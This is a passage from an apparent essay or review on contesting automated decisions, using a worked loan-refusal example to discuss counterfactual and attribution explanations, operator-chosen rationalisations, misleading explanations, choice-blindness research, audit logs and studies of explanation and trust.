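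The staff user's form of control is the override. *Contestable AI by Design*, a framework for building systems that people can dispute, gives staff interactive controls for correcting or overriding outputs, and gives affected people separate tools for contesting them. For a loan officer, an explanation can suggest which entry to compare with the bank statements. If the software blocks every approval below 40, the same explanation merely lets the officer tell the applicant what went wrong. An override also settles only one file. The officer can approve this loan, but the false late payments stay on the credit record for the next lender to find. (Whether staff use such powers well is a separate question, which comes up later.)

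Some people object to the system itself, and neither an appeal nor an override can resolve that objection. Somebody who thinks a bank should not count credit use, or that a welfare agency should not score claimants, wants a regulator, a court or an elected body to change or end the practice. Explaining one refusal does little to help them. The public needs to know the rules, the error rates and who bears the errors, and it needs people who will act on that information. *Transparent to whom* (2018) argues that nobody can hold algorithms to account without a critical audience. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes giving affected groups their own right to contest AI systems, so that the work does not fall on whichever individual has the energy for it.

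Individual appeals can still contribute to public control. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover a system-wide error. If a credit agency has been merging the files of customers who share a name, a refused applicant's complaint may be the first sign. But somebody has to collect the complaints and notice that they are alike.

### Three decisions about one applicant

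In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) give the most exact account so far of what the applicant would have to show to get the refusal overturned. They expect applicants and operators to settle most disputes without a court, so they look for evidence that should persuade an operator by its own standards. To do this, they separate three decisions about the same person.

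The bank would like to lend to people who will repay. Let y be 1 if this applicant would repay and 0 if not. The normatively correct decision is simply

d\* = y

"Normative" here refers to the bank's own aim, and says nothing about whether the aim is a good one.

The bank cannot observe y in advance, so it relies on features x, such as income and late payments. Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with those features repays, and τ the lowest probability the bank will tolerate. The epistemically correct decision, the one the features warrant, is

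d(x) = approve if p(x) > τ, otherwise refuse

A bank that decides this way accepts that it will sometimes lend to people who default and turn away people who would have paid.

It does not know p(x) either. It has a model's estimate of it, p̂, and it has the features on file, x̃, which may differ from the real ones. The actual decision is therefore

d̂(x̃) = approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise refuse

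Suppose that both of the applicant's late payments belong to another customer, and that people who score 40 or more on the bank's formula repay often enough for the bank, while people who score below 40 do not. The actual decision, based on her file, is to refuse the loan because she scores 31. The epistemically correct decision, based on her true record, is to approve it because she scores 50 + 15 − 0 − 18 = 47. The normatively correct decision depends on whether she would repay, which nobody knows yet.

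From these definitions Freiesleben and colleagues derive four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether this person would repay | Overlooked facts |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what this person's true features warrant | Wrong data; equally good models that disagree |
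| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about somebody with similar features | Counterfactuals or Anchors, combined with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for somebody similar, even if every decision is right | LIME, combined with a sound intuition |

Neither of the explanations the bank might send would reveal the false entries on her file. The feature attribution, which shows −12 points for late payments, is faithful because the entries on file did produce her score of 31. The counterfactual advice to cut credit use to 22.5% would also work, because it would raise her score to exactly 40 and the bank would approve her with the false entries still on file.

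The attribution comes closer to revealing the error. On her true record, having no late payments would have added 4 points to her score, because the average applicant has half a late payment. An applicant who is certain she has never paid late will object to the −12 for late payments, but one who assumes she must have forgotten a bill may spend months paying down her card to qualify for a loan she should already have had.

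### Why explanations find errors only nearby

In 2018 the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas described how an explanation might expose a bad decision. If the explanation conflicts with what people know about the world, they have reason to suspect the model. Freiesleben and colleagues test this idea on three intuitions, pairing each with a well-known explanation method.

People expect similar applicants to get the same decision, and a counterfactual can show two similar applicants who get different ones. They expect certain inputs to push in one direction, so that asking for more money never helps an application, and LIME can show a weight with the wrong sign. They also think that some facts are reason enough for a decision, and Anchors looks for a short rule such that nearly all similar cases that satisfy it get the same output.

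Freiesleben and colleagues produced such conflicts with German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 borrowers, 700 of them good risks. They trained a decision tree with no size limit and searched for the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. This applicant had asked for a loan of 1,344 and would have been approved for 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight. The tree classified 68% of the test cases correctly, slightly worse than approving everybody, so the example illustrates a conflict but doesn't show how often a decent model produces one.

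When a model approves one of two nearly identical people and rejects the other, it looks like an error. If both should get the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but that may be the person it approved.

A made-up bank from Freiesleben and colleagues' proofs illustrates this. The bank lends if the chance of repayment is above 50%. It uses a single feature, which equals each applicant's true chance of repayment. Its model's output is twice that chance up to 50%, then falls back to zero as the chance rises to 100%. Here are five applicants to this bank.

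| Applicant | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Warranted decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| B | 26% | 52% | Refuse | Approve |
| C | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |
| D | 74% | 52% | Approve | Approve |
| E | 80% | 40% | Approve | Refuse |

A can point to B, who is almost the same and got the loan, and E can point to D in the same way. Both inconsistencies are real, but only E's refusal is a mistake. In A's case, the bank's mistake was approving B. Around C, the estimate falls as the true chance rises, so LIME would give a weight with the wrong sign. Yet the bank is right to approve C and everyone else with a true chance between 50% and 75%. An Anchors rule such as "approve anyone between 25% and 75%" would describe this model perfectly, but it would cover both C and B, whom the bank should have refused.

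All this assumes that the intuition is sound, and often it isn't. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can sign a contract. A higher income does not always mean a safer borrower, because a very high income can go with irregular self-employment.

Nearby errors are thus a reason to look harder at a decision, though a weak one, because most models make errors somewhere. Freiesleben and colleagues add that a wrong decision always comes with an error in the neighbourhood, but their proof assumes that the data on file are correct. In the loan example, the data are wrong but the bank's formula is right about everybody, so no explanation can reveal a conflict with intuition, however long the applicant searches.

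### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues therefore turn to three kinds of evidence that do bear on the individual case.

Equally good models may disagree about a person, as the rule lists did about the 24-year-old with two prior offences. Which model an operator ends up with depends partly on arbitrary choices in training. Suppose 30 of 100 equally good models would approve a bank's applicant and 70 would refuse her. A model picked at random has a 70% chance of being wrong about her if approval is warranted, and a 30% chance if refusal is warranted. Nobody knows which decision is warranted, but the chance of error is at least 30% either way. In general, it is at least the share of models in the minority.

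That is useful to know, and Freiesleben and colleagues want operators to report it to the people concerned. It seems weaker grounds for reversal than they suggest. The smaller share can never exceed half, so this figure alone cannot show that a decision is more likely wrong than right. If the bank's model refuses her and 70 of the 100 would approve, she has a good argument for reversal. If only 30 would, she has a good argument for a second look. If all 100 refuse her, they may all be using the same false entries, in which case their agreement is no evidence that the refusal is right.

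Wrong data are the strongest evidence in the loan example. If the applicant can prove her true features, and the bank's own model approves her on them, the refusal cannot stand. This argument assumes that the model is right, but the bank can hardly object to that without questioning the model it relies on. To make the argument, she needs to see the data the bank used and to have what Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access, which lets her enter other values and see the result. She enters zero late payments, gets 47, and attaches a letter from the credit agency to prove her payment record.

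The last kind of evidence consists of facts the model never considered. Suppose the late payments were hers after all, but both fell due while she was in hospital, and she paid them within a week of coming home. The formula has no input for this. Freiesleben and colleagues think an automated decision should be open to such evidence, just as a professor who accuses a student of cheating will consider the student's handwritten notes and drafts. They appeal to the principle, which they trace to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, that a belief should rest on all the available evidence. They also prove that a perfect model with extra features makes, on average, no more wrong decisions than a perfect model without them.

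But a bank has no perfect model that includes hospital stays, so the guarantee does not apply to the official who reads her letter. That official may weigh the new fact badly or respond to how well she writes. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the burden now falls on the applicant to explain why the fact should matter, and that the result is a negotiation. They think operators have most reason to listen where the model predicts poorly or its prediction for the person is uncertain.

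Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their scheme. It holds the operator to its own standards, so it doesn't help a person who thinks those standards are wrong. It also assumes that both sides want the correct answer. A bank loses money by refusing good borrowers, so it has some reason to welcome a correction, but an agency under pressure to cut spending may be less willing to find out that it stopped the wrong person's benefits. The researchers leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when interests conflict.

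### Putting questions to the model

Huang and Grote start from that conflict and ask which kinds of error a counterfactual explanation can reveal to someone when their opponent chooses what to disclose.

Counterfactuals work best on direct discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have got an interview" may be enough by itself to demand a review. The counterfactual doesn't have to describe the smallest change that would have helped. If a candidate called Kenji would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he had been white, Huang and Grote hold that he may rely on the second fact even if the employer's software would only ever have told him the first.

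Clearing a model of discrimination takes many more such statements. The outcome might have been the same if the person had been white, or if the person had been a man, but different if the person had been a white man. Every combination therefore has to be checked, so two suspect characteristics require three checks and five require 31. Each check is easy to run, but somebody has to decide to run it, and an operator that picks the counterfactuals can leave out the damaging ones. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term they take from the philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

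A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual explanation, he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. That reasoning is sensible for most vegans, who may get too little iron, but not for Yaojun, who has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, his thalassaemia is an overlooked fact. He can learn from the counterfactual that his diet drove the result, but this helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the reasoning is wrong in his case.

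Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find mistakes in the data. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because an out-of-date figure on file shows her debts as too high for her income. She can discover the error only if the bank happens to tell her the ratio that would have brought approval, since she can then work out that she already meets it. It would be simpler to show her the record and ask whether it is correct, and the same is true of the two late payments.

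Huang and Grote's remedy is to let affected people ask the model several questions of their own, with a case worker to help choose them. In the loan example, the applicant can learn more this way than from any explanation the bank was likely to choose for her, even if the bank refuses to show her the file. She enters what she knows to be true, which is an income of 30 thousand, no late payments and 45% credit use, and the model returns 47. Since the bank gave her 31, something in her file must be wrong. With one late payment she gets 39, and with two she gets 31. Credit use of 85% with no late payments would also give 31, so she should still ask for the record.

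The number of questions has to be limited, because with enough of them an outsider could rebuild the model or infer private facts about the people in its training data. Huang and Grote suggest that a person could start with the most plausible suspicion, or ask different kinds of questions, such as demographic and financial ones. A case worker who knows the model and has seen earlier disputes will choose questions better than someone doing so for the first time. The arrangement would cost money, and people who are already well off may be the quickest to learn how to benefit from the answers. Huang and Grote present it as one workable arrangement among several. They also restrict it to fully automated decisions, because when an official decides with a model's help, the person contesting the decision also has to find out what the official did with the output.

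Stewart proposes much the same thing as a legal right that would apply before anyone files a lawsuit. The applicant would direct the inquiry, and the operator could keep the inner workings of its model secret.

### Experiments on control

In the 1970s, the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker studied how people judge legal disputes and distinguished two kinds of control. Process control is influence over the evidence and arguments that reach the decision-maker, and decision control is influence over the outcome. They argued that people who hand the outcome to a judge still care a great deal about process control. An applicant who can question the model or submit new facts has process control, while an officer who can override the model has decision control. An explanation gives the applicant neither kind of control unless she can respond to it.

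Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, compared explanation and decision control in a laboratory. Small groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. The interface explained the fairness standard behind the algorithm's division, showed how each member's stated preferences had led to the result, and then let the group adjust the division together. Explaining the fairness standard did not by itself make people think the result was fairer. Explaining the result raised perceived fairness for some people and lowered it for others. Letting the group change the division raised it for participants generally.

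People used the adjustments to fit the division to circumstances the algorithm did not account for, and by trying to improve on it they also learned that no division would please everybody. The experiment is weaker evidence about control without explanation, because the groups had already seen the explanations when they began to adjust. Also, a group dividing things among its own members has far more power than a person dealing with a bank.

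Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied people in something like the staff user's position. Participants forecast students' percentiles on a standardised maths test and earned money for accuracy. They could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model, and they learned that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model. Of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, although they had been given no better explanation of the model.

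A further experiment varied how much people could adjust the model's forecasts. When they couldn't adjust them, 47% chose to use the model. When they could adjust them by up to 2, 5 or 10 percentiles, 68%, 71% and 71% did. Participants who could adjust the forecasts also forecast better, because more of them used the model and most people forecast worse without it.

Letting people adjust the model's estimates by 2 percentiles made them almost as willing to accept it as letting them adjust by 10, even though 2 percentiles is very little for a model that misses by 17.5. These experiments are therefore good evidence that control makes people more willing to accept an algorithm, but poor evidence that the control is worth having. A bank could exploit this as easily as a reassuring letter, for instance by letting applicants reorder their documents or add a comment that no official ever reads.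 A questionnaire about fairness does not measure whether a refused applicant's correction can change a 31 to a 47, which is what matters to her.

### When control depends on an explanation

Defenders of explanation reply that control helps people little if they do not know what to do with it. Kaminski and Urban, who want a right to contest decisions, warn that people will be unable to do so meaningfully if operators handle notice and transparency badly.

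Stewart's collection of 168 legal cases about algorithms, from 2012 to 2025, seems to support the reply, at least if the reply is about evidence. Among cases that have ended, people contesting a decision won 101 of the 109 in which they obtained some evidence about how the system had behaved, and 1 of the 11 in which they obtained none. Wins include settlements of at least $50,000 and formal findings by a regulator.

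The gap is too large to take at face value. Stewart admits that claimants with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence, and draws no causal conclusion. The collection also includes enforcement actions chosen because they had ended in a settlement or a formal finding, so the selection method guaranteed some of the victories. One person did all the coding. That person counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with good cases usually can. Another 17 cases without evidence are still open.

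Six of the cases, all concerning online platforms, show the reverse problem. The claimants had full access to evidence about the algorithms but lost every case, because a US statute known as Section 230 shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

The reply is strongest when the affected person knows something that the operator does not. Only the applicant can say that the late payments are not hers, and Yaojun may be the only one who would think to mention his blood disorder. Neither will do so unless they learn that payments or diet decided the outcome. The reply also holds for recourse, for the reasons Vredenburgh gives.

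People can sometimes correct an automated decision without knowing what caused it. A cardholder can dispute a charge, and a legislature can ban a kind of scoring, without an explanation of any single output. In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained $365,000 from iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose hiring software had filtered out older applicants. According to Stewart, the evidence was a pattern in the outputs that became visible when somebody compared the applicants. An explanation sent to any one applicant would have been less useful than that comparison.

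Even when control requires information, it may require much less than XAI methods provide. This applicant would have got her loan if the bank had sent her a letter listing the three entries it used, without their weights, along with a form for correcting them and a promise to recalculate the score. Someone who accepts the entries but objects to the 8 points per late payment needs the formula, and a bank or regulator willing to reconsider it.

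## The case that explanations serve to rationalise decisions

When a bank refuses an applicant, it writes any letter explaining the refusal, and it would rather she accepted the decision than disputed it. Some critics conclude that explanations of automated decisions will tend to be rationalisations, meaning reasons that operators give because people will accept them. This can happen without anyone at the bank lying, because many explanations fit the same refusal, the bank picks one, the applicant cannot check the choice, and an acceptable reason is easier to produce than a better decision.

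Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, base their argument on the difference between cooperative and adversarial settings. A company that builds a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it wants the most helpful explanations possible. A bank that has refused a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it has an incentive to give her one she cannot contest. Much of the technical research on explanation methods assumes a cooperative setting, but the legal debate is mostly about adversarial ones.

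Repeated dealings can keep people honest. A customer who sees the same adviser for years can compare the adviser's explanations with what happens later, and will leave if the explanations keep turning out false. But a refused applicant gets one letter and may never deal with the bank again.

### Many explanations for one refusal

The applicant in the loan example was 9 points short. Besides the three changes in the first section, she could have closed the gap with one fewer late payment and 2 thousand more in income, or with credit use of 35% and 10 thousand more in income. All of these statements are true, and the example has only three inputs. The German Credit dataset has 20 facts about each borrower, and Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

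Feature attributions also vary with the method used. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to a model's prediction of one person's income from census data. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, while another method attributed the largest share to capital gains. The operator also chooses the method's settings and the group with which it compares the person. As the American rules on credit notices showed, changing the comparison group can remove credit use from the list of reasons.

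The explanation also depends on the choice of model. On a set of medical records, two models made the same prediction for 94% of the patients, but SHAP could explain a shared prediction quite differently depending on which model had made it. On the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for its output. That is a fair criticism of attributions, which depend on a convention for dividing credit among the inputs. It doesn't apply to counterfactuals, which are either true or false, but the operator can still choose which true counterfactual to give. Martens and colleagues imagine a carmaker that explains a crash of its self-driving car by citing poor road conditions and leaving out the car's slow brakes. The explanation may be correct,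 but it shifts blame away from the carmaker.

### The bouncer's reason

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare an online service that explains its decisions to a club bouncer. This bouncer turns people away because of the colour of their skin, which is illegal, so he gives them another reason. Suppose he tells a man that the club doesn't allow trainers. The man can see that he is wearing trainers, but not whether the bouncer lets in other people who are wearing them.

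A refused applicant can likewise check that the stated reason is true of her and consistent with the refusal, but she cannot check whether the bank applies it to everyone. Le Merrer and Trédan proved that an operator can always find an explanation that passes both checks and hides the real factors behind the decision. The applicant therefore cannot rule out discrimination from a single explanation.

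Campaigners catch bouncers who discriminate by sending pairs of people who differ only in the characteristic in question. Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how many pairs one customer of an online lender would need for the same test. They trained neural networks on the German Credit dataset, then swapped borrowers' employment, age, sex and marital status, and whether they were foreigners. Swapping all four changed the decision in about 4% of cases. To be 99% confident that a lender did not discriminate on these facts, a customer would have to submit about 160 pairs of invented applications. Testing sex and marital status alone would take 2,555 pairs, and the lender could block anyone who applied that often.

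All this concerns what operators can do, and there is much less evidence about what they actually do. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a study by Andreou and colleagues of the Facebook button that tells users why they are seeing an advertisement. The study found that the button's explanations were incomplete and sometimes misleading, which falls well short of showing that Facebook meant to deceive anyone.

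### What an acceptable reason saves

Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 applicants a year, and 300 of the refusals are mistakes that each cost it 600 dollars in lost profit. Rechecking every refused file by hand at 50 dollars each would cost 500,000 dollars and recover at most 180,000. Rechecking would pay only if more than one refusal in twelve were a mistake. An automatic letter explaining each refusal costs almost nothing. The 300 people wrongly refused may lose a house or a business, but those losses don't appear in the bank's accounts.

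On the same figures, the conflict is only partial. If applicants who object are right one time in five, rechecking their files brings in an average of 120 dollars for every 50 spent. This bank should therefore want explanations that encourage well-founded objections and discourage the rest. A welfare agency that saves money with every refusal has no such incentive and only has to worry about the cost of appeals.

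### Misleading explanations and trust

Researchers have shown that explanations can make a discriminatory model look fair. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) measured how such explanations affected trust among 41 law students who knew at least something about bail decisions. The model predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. It used race and gender, which the students had overwhelmingly said it should leave out. Each student saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

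| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9% |
| An explanation that disclosed the use of race and gender | 10% |
| First misleading explanation | 70% |
| Second misleading explanation | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but a jump from one in ten to at least seven in ten is hard to put down to chance. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes. All three explanations matched the model's predictions for at least 97% of the defendants in the test data. Such agreement is a common measure of an explanation's quality, but it did not keep the students from being misled.

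Lakkaraju and Bastani let another six students explore different explanations of the model for themselves, and only one trusted the model. This mildly supports Huang and Grote's proposal to let applicants ask their own questions. But six people is a very small sample, and the tool was not designed to hide anything from them.

### People's own reasons

Putting a human official in charge may not solve the problem, because officials may not know why they decided as they did. Psychologists have doubted that people can reliably explain their own judgements since Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed the evidence and proposed that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes involved. In one of the studies, passers-by judged items of clothing laid out in a row. The experimenters varied the positions at random, yet people strongly favoured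 whatever lay furthest to the right. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned the position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had played a part when asked.

The lesson is still disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite this study against introspection mistake what introspection is supposed to report on. Even if so, anyone who relied on the passers-by to explain why the right-hand item was preferred would have got the wrong answer.

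Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to explain choices they had not made. Each of 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted every later sign of detection. Some participants who had chosen a blonde woman but were handed a photograph of a dark-haired one said they liked her dark hair. Raters who did not know which choices were real found the reasons for the swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons for real choices.

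In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) found evidence that many people do notice the swaps. They ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people, measured their pupils, and asked them afterwards which pictures had been swapped. Participants identified 135 of the 206 swaps they had not reported at the time, and their pupils had widened at unreported swaps too. Most of the 135 came from the version with colour photographs. With faces, as in the original study, participants identified only 20 of 68, though they may have forgotten which unfamiliar faces they had chosen. Grassi and colleagues also warn that their findings may not fully apply to card tricks.

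The challenge implies that people know their own choices but are not always candid about them. In the experiment with colour photographs, ten participants reported no swaps while they were happening. Eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for the swapped pictures, and nearly all ten had assumed that the swaps were part of the experiment. They knew the choice was not theirs but gave a reason because somebody had asked for one. An official who signs a refusal produced by software is in much the same position when asked to explain it.

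So the argument from rationalisation counts against human reasons as much as machine ones, and replacing the model with a loan officer would not make the stated reasons more faithful. The people in these experiments had nothing to gain from persuading anyone, and many were probably sincere, whereas the bank can choose its reason with the applicant's reaction in mind. A paired test works in both cases, because it shows whether a bouncer discriminates even if he honestly believes he turned someone away because of their shoes. Software is much easier to test this way, because an auditor can run the same file through a model twice with one fact changed, while a loan officer who sees the file again will remember it.

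### Persuasive language models

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) warned in *The Case Against Explainability* that a right to explanation could in some cases do affected people more harm than good. They started from the purposes that reasons serve in law. Reasons help people challenge decisions, show them respect, make officials decide more carefully, and strengthen the decision-maker's authority by making the decision easier to accept.

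Wasserman Rozen and colleagues found that explanations of AI decisions do badly at everything except strengthening authority. An official who expects to justify a refusal slows down and reconsiders, but software does not. Language models added to their concern, because early tests had found that GPT-4 could write reasonable and coherent explanations even for wrong answers. Such a model could also tailor an explanation to each reader. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also cite a 2017 survey by Nunes and Jannach, which found that researchers were increasingly studying explanations as a way to win trust and persuade people, while work on transparency had levelled off or declined.

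This was a forecast that Wasserman Rozen and colleagues did not test on refused applicants. Language models now write much better than they did then, which makes the worry about persuasion more serious. Martens and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2025 about AI explanations of every kind, but did not test how persuasive language models are either. An applicant can also ask a language model to help her question the bank's letter, although the model will not have access to her file.

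The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a duty to give reasons cannot improve an automated decision. The duty puts no pressure on software, but it may put pressure on the people who choose the software's inputs. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues concede this and expect the effect to be small. It probably depends on when the reasons have to be given. A bank that must justify including credit use in its formula before it scores anyone may look for evidence that credit use predicts default, whereas a bank that only has to explain refusals afterwards can reword its refusal letters without changing the formula.

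### Safeguards against false reasons

The most direct safeguard is therefore to make operators commit in advance. The bank could file with a regulator its inputs, its grounds for using each one, and a fixed rule for selecting the reasons it gives to refused applicants. It could then no longer choose the reason least likely to lead to a complaint.

For a public body, committing in advance also means saying what the system is for. Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy, explains in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* that this is awkward because an algorithm needs a precise aim. Many policies are compromises between people with different goals, and they survive because nobody spells out the aim.

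Coyle's example is the algorithm that graded British school pupils when the pandemic stopped their exams. It gave most weight to matching each school's grades from earlier years, so it marked down the best pupils at schools that usually did poorly. Small classes were exempt, which favoured private schools. The purpose was to prevent grade inflation, but keeping every school's grades in line with its past was bound to be unfair to some pupils. The government had not stated this purpose publicly beforehand, and she thinks statisticians might have warned it of the unfairness if it had. The government dropped the results within days.

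Coyle reports that some scholars welcome this kind of exposure because people can then argue about the aim itself. A government can set up emergency loans for businesses without deciding whether the point is to save jobs or to get the money back, but it has to choose before it can automate the decisions. Coyle doubts that openness will settle such conflicts. Still, a stated aim makes rationalisation harder. A ministry that has announced that each school's grades must match its past results cannot claim afterwards that the algorithm rewarded individual merit.

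Promises made in advance are of little use without a record of what happened. A log of each decision would hold the inputs, the model version and the output. If the bank cited "employment stability" in its letter, an inspector would see that the log contains no such input. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues list preserving records among the benefits of giving reasons in law, and the draft of the EU's AI Act that Bordt and colleagues examined included a duty to keep logs.

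A regulator with access to the model can do far more than a customer. A customer who submitted 2,555 pairs of applications would be blocked, but an examiner who can query the model directly could easily run them all. Bordt and colleagues advise such an examiner to ignore the operator's explanations and test the decisions. They admit that even with full access to the code and training data, the examiner could not say which of several consistent explanations was correct, or object to a design choice that works well. They also acknowledge that regulators may not have the staff to check a system built by a large team. They conclude that a society unwilling to leave operators any discretion would have to forbid opaque models. They expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this where interests conflict.

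Where no regulator has access, customers can pool what they see. Researchers once used 43 Uber accounts to study how the company raised its prices at busy times. Le Merrer and Trédan also suggest adapting the cryptographic methods that let a storage company prove it still holds a customer's files. An operator might then prove that its explanation came from the model that made the decision, but Le Merrer and Trédan knew of no such method when they wrote.

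Fines deter operators from giving false reasons only if regulators can catch them. Suppose false reasons save a bank 100,000 dollars a year in complaints. If a regulator would catch the bank once in twenty years on average, the fine has to exceed 2 million dollars to outweigh the savings. With logs and direct access, the regulator might catch it every second year, and the fine would only have to exceed 200,000 dollars. Martens and colleagues favour moving some of the burden to developers, who would have to tell regulators in advance how their explanations could mislead or cause harm.

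A bank can avoid such a fine by giving only some of its true reasons, for instance by citing the applicant's credit use but not her late payments. To prevent that, the law would have to require the bank to list everything that counted against her.

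## Do explanations raise the trust of the people affected?

Explanations in general have a much smaller effect on trust than Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading ones, which raised it greatly. Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies from a search covering 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.174 to 0.218, so the correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance.

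The correlation is small, though. Squaring it gives about 0.04, so explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in people's trust. Suppose a bank sends explanations to half of the applicants it refuses and bare refusals to the rest. If we picked one applicant at random from each half, the one with the explanation would trust the bank more about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. This assumes a correlation of the same size and trust ratings that follow a bell curve. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract, but the scale they use later in the paper classes correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak.

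The results also vary from study to study. Atf and Lewis's heterogeneity test estimated that about 78% of this variation is beyond what chance would produce. They put the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about 0.01 and 0.38. Explanations therefore do practically nothing for trust in some settings and a fair amount in others. The narrow interval around 0.196 shows how precisely the studies estimate the average, so a bank cannot use it to predict how its own letters would affect trust.

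Part of the disagreement comes from pooling studies that used different methods and tested different kinds of explanation. Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires and 30 with interviews or observation. The explanations ranged from SHAP output to models simple enough to read, and 40 studies presented them on interactive dashboards, which suit an analyst better than a refused applicant waiting for a letter. Atf and Lewis give no separate figure for affected people. They also do not distinguish between experiments that withheld the explanation from some participants and surveys in which the same people rate a system's explainability and their trust in it. Someone who likes a system will probably rate it highly on both, which produces a correlation even if the explanations had no effect.

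### Letters from German authorities

We can learn more about affected people from individual experiments than from the average. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested official letters on 4,250 people, a sample that matched the German population in age, gender and education. Each participant read about three applicants: an Afghan asylum seeker who wanted to move from a reception centre in Cologne to one in Hamburg, near his sister; a mother looking for a bilingual daycare place within walking distance for her three-year-old; and a business psychology graduate applying for a master's degree in psychology.

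After each story, participants saw the authority's decision. Some saw letters with an official's signature, while others saw unsigned letters stating that the decision was entirely automated. The letters also gave one of five kinds of reason. In the daycare case, where the authority had no place to offer, these were:

- no reason at all
- an empty reason, which said only that the authority allocates places under the "applicable regulations"
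- the general rule, which is that allocation depends on the capacity of the daycare centres the parent has chosen
- the rule and a counterfactual explanation, which said that the mother could have received an offer if she had considered centres further from home
- the rule and a causal explanation, which said that the centres she had chosen had no places free.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how fairly the applicant was treated, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. The table shows how many points each kind of reason added to this average compared with a letter that gave no reason.

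| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reason | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Counterfactual explanation | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Causal explanation | +0.82 | +1.22 |

These effects are large. Judging by the reported standard errors, participants' average ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so a causal explanation raised the perceived fairness of an automated decision by nearly one standard deviation. The pooled correlation of 0.196 corresponds to only about 0.4 standard deviations. The difference probably arises partly because the explanation was compared with a refusal that gave no reason, which is a very low baseline.

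People rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones regardless of the reasons given, but specific reasons narrowed the gap from almost 0.6 points to about 0.2, and nearly closed it for university admissions. German administrative law makes exceptions to the duty to give reasons when a decision is automated. If the goal is perceived fairness, these exceptions are counterproductive, because specific reasons improve the ratings of automated decisions more than those of human ones.

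Henning and Langenbach measured perceived fairness rather than trust, though the two tend to go together. In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), an experiment with fewer than 60 participants, ratings of procedural fairness had a correlation of 0.78 with ratings of trustworthiness. Their correlation with ratings of understandability was only 0.23 and not statistically significant. People may therefore find a process fair, and trust it, without understanding it much better.

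In an experiment summarised by Henning and Langenbach, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) measured trustworthiness directly and found that a causal explanation of an automated decision can make the system seem more trustworthy than no explanation. The evidence on which kind of explanation works best is mixed. Warren and colleagues found that counterfactual explanations produced more trust than causal ones in a scenario about legal limits for drivers, while Henning and Langenbach found no overall difference in fairness. In the daycare case people preferred the causal explanation, perhaps because the counterfactual sounds like criticism of a mother for wanting a place near her home.

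### What an empty reason achieves

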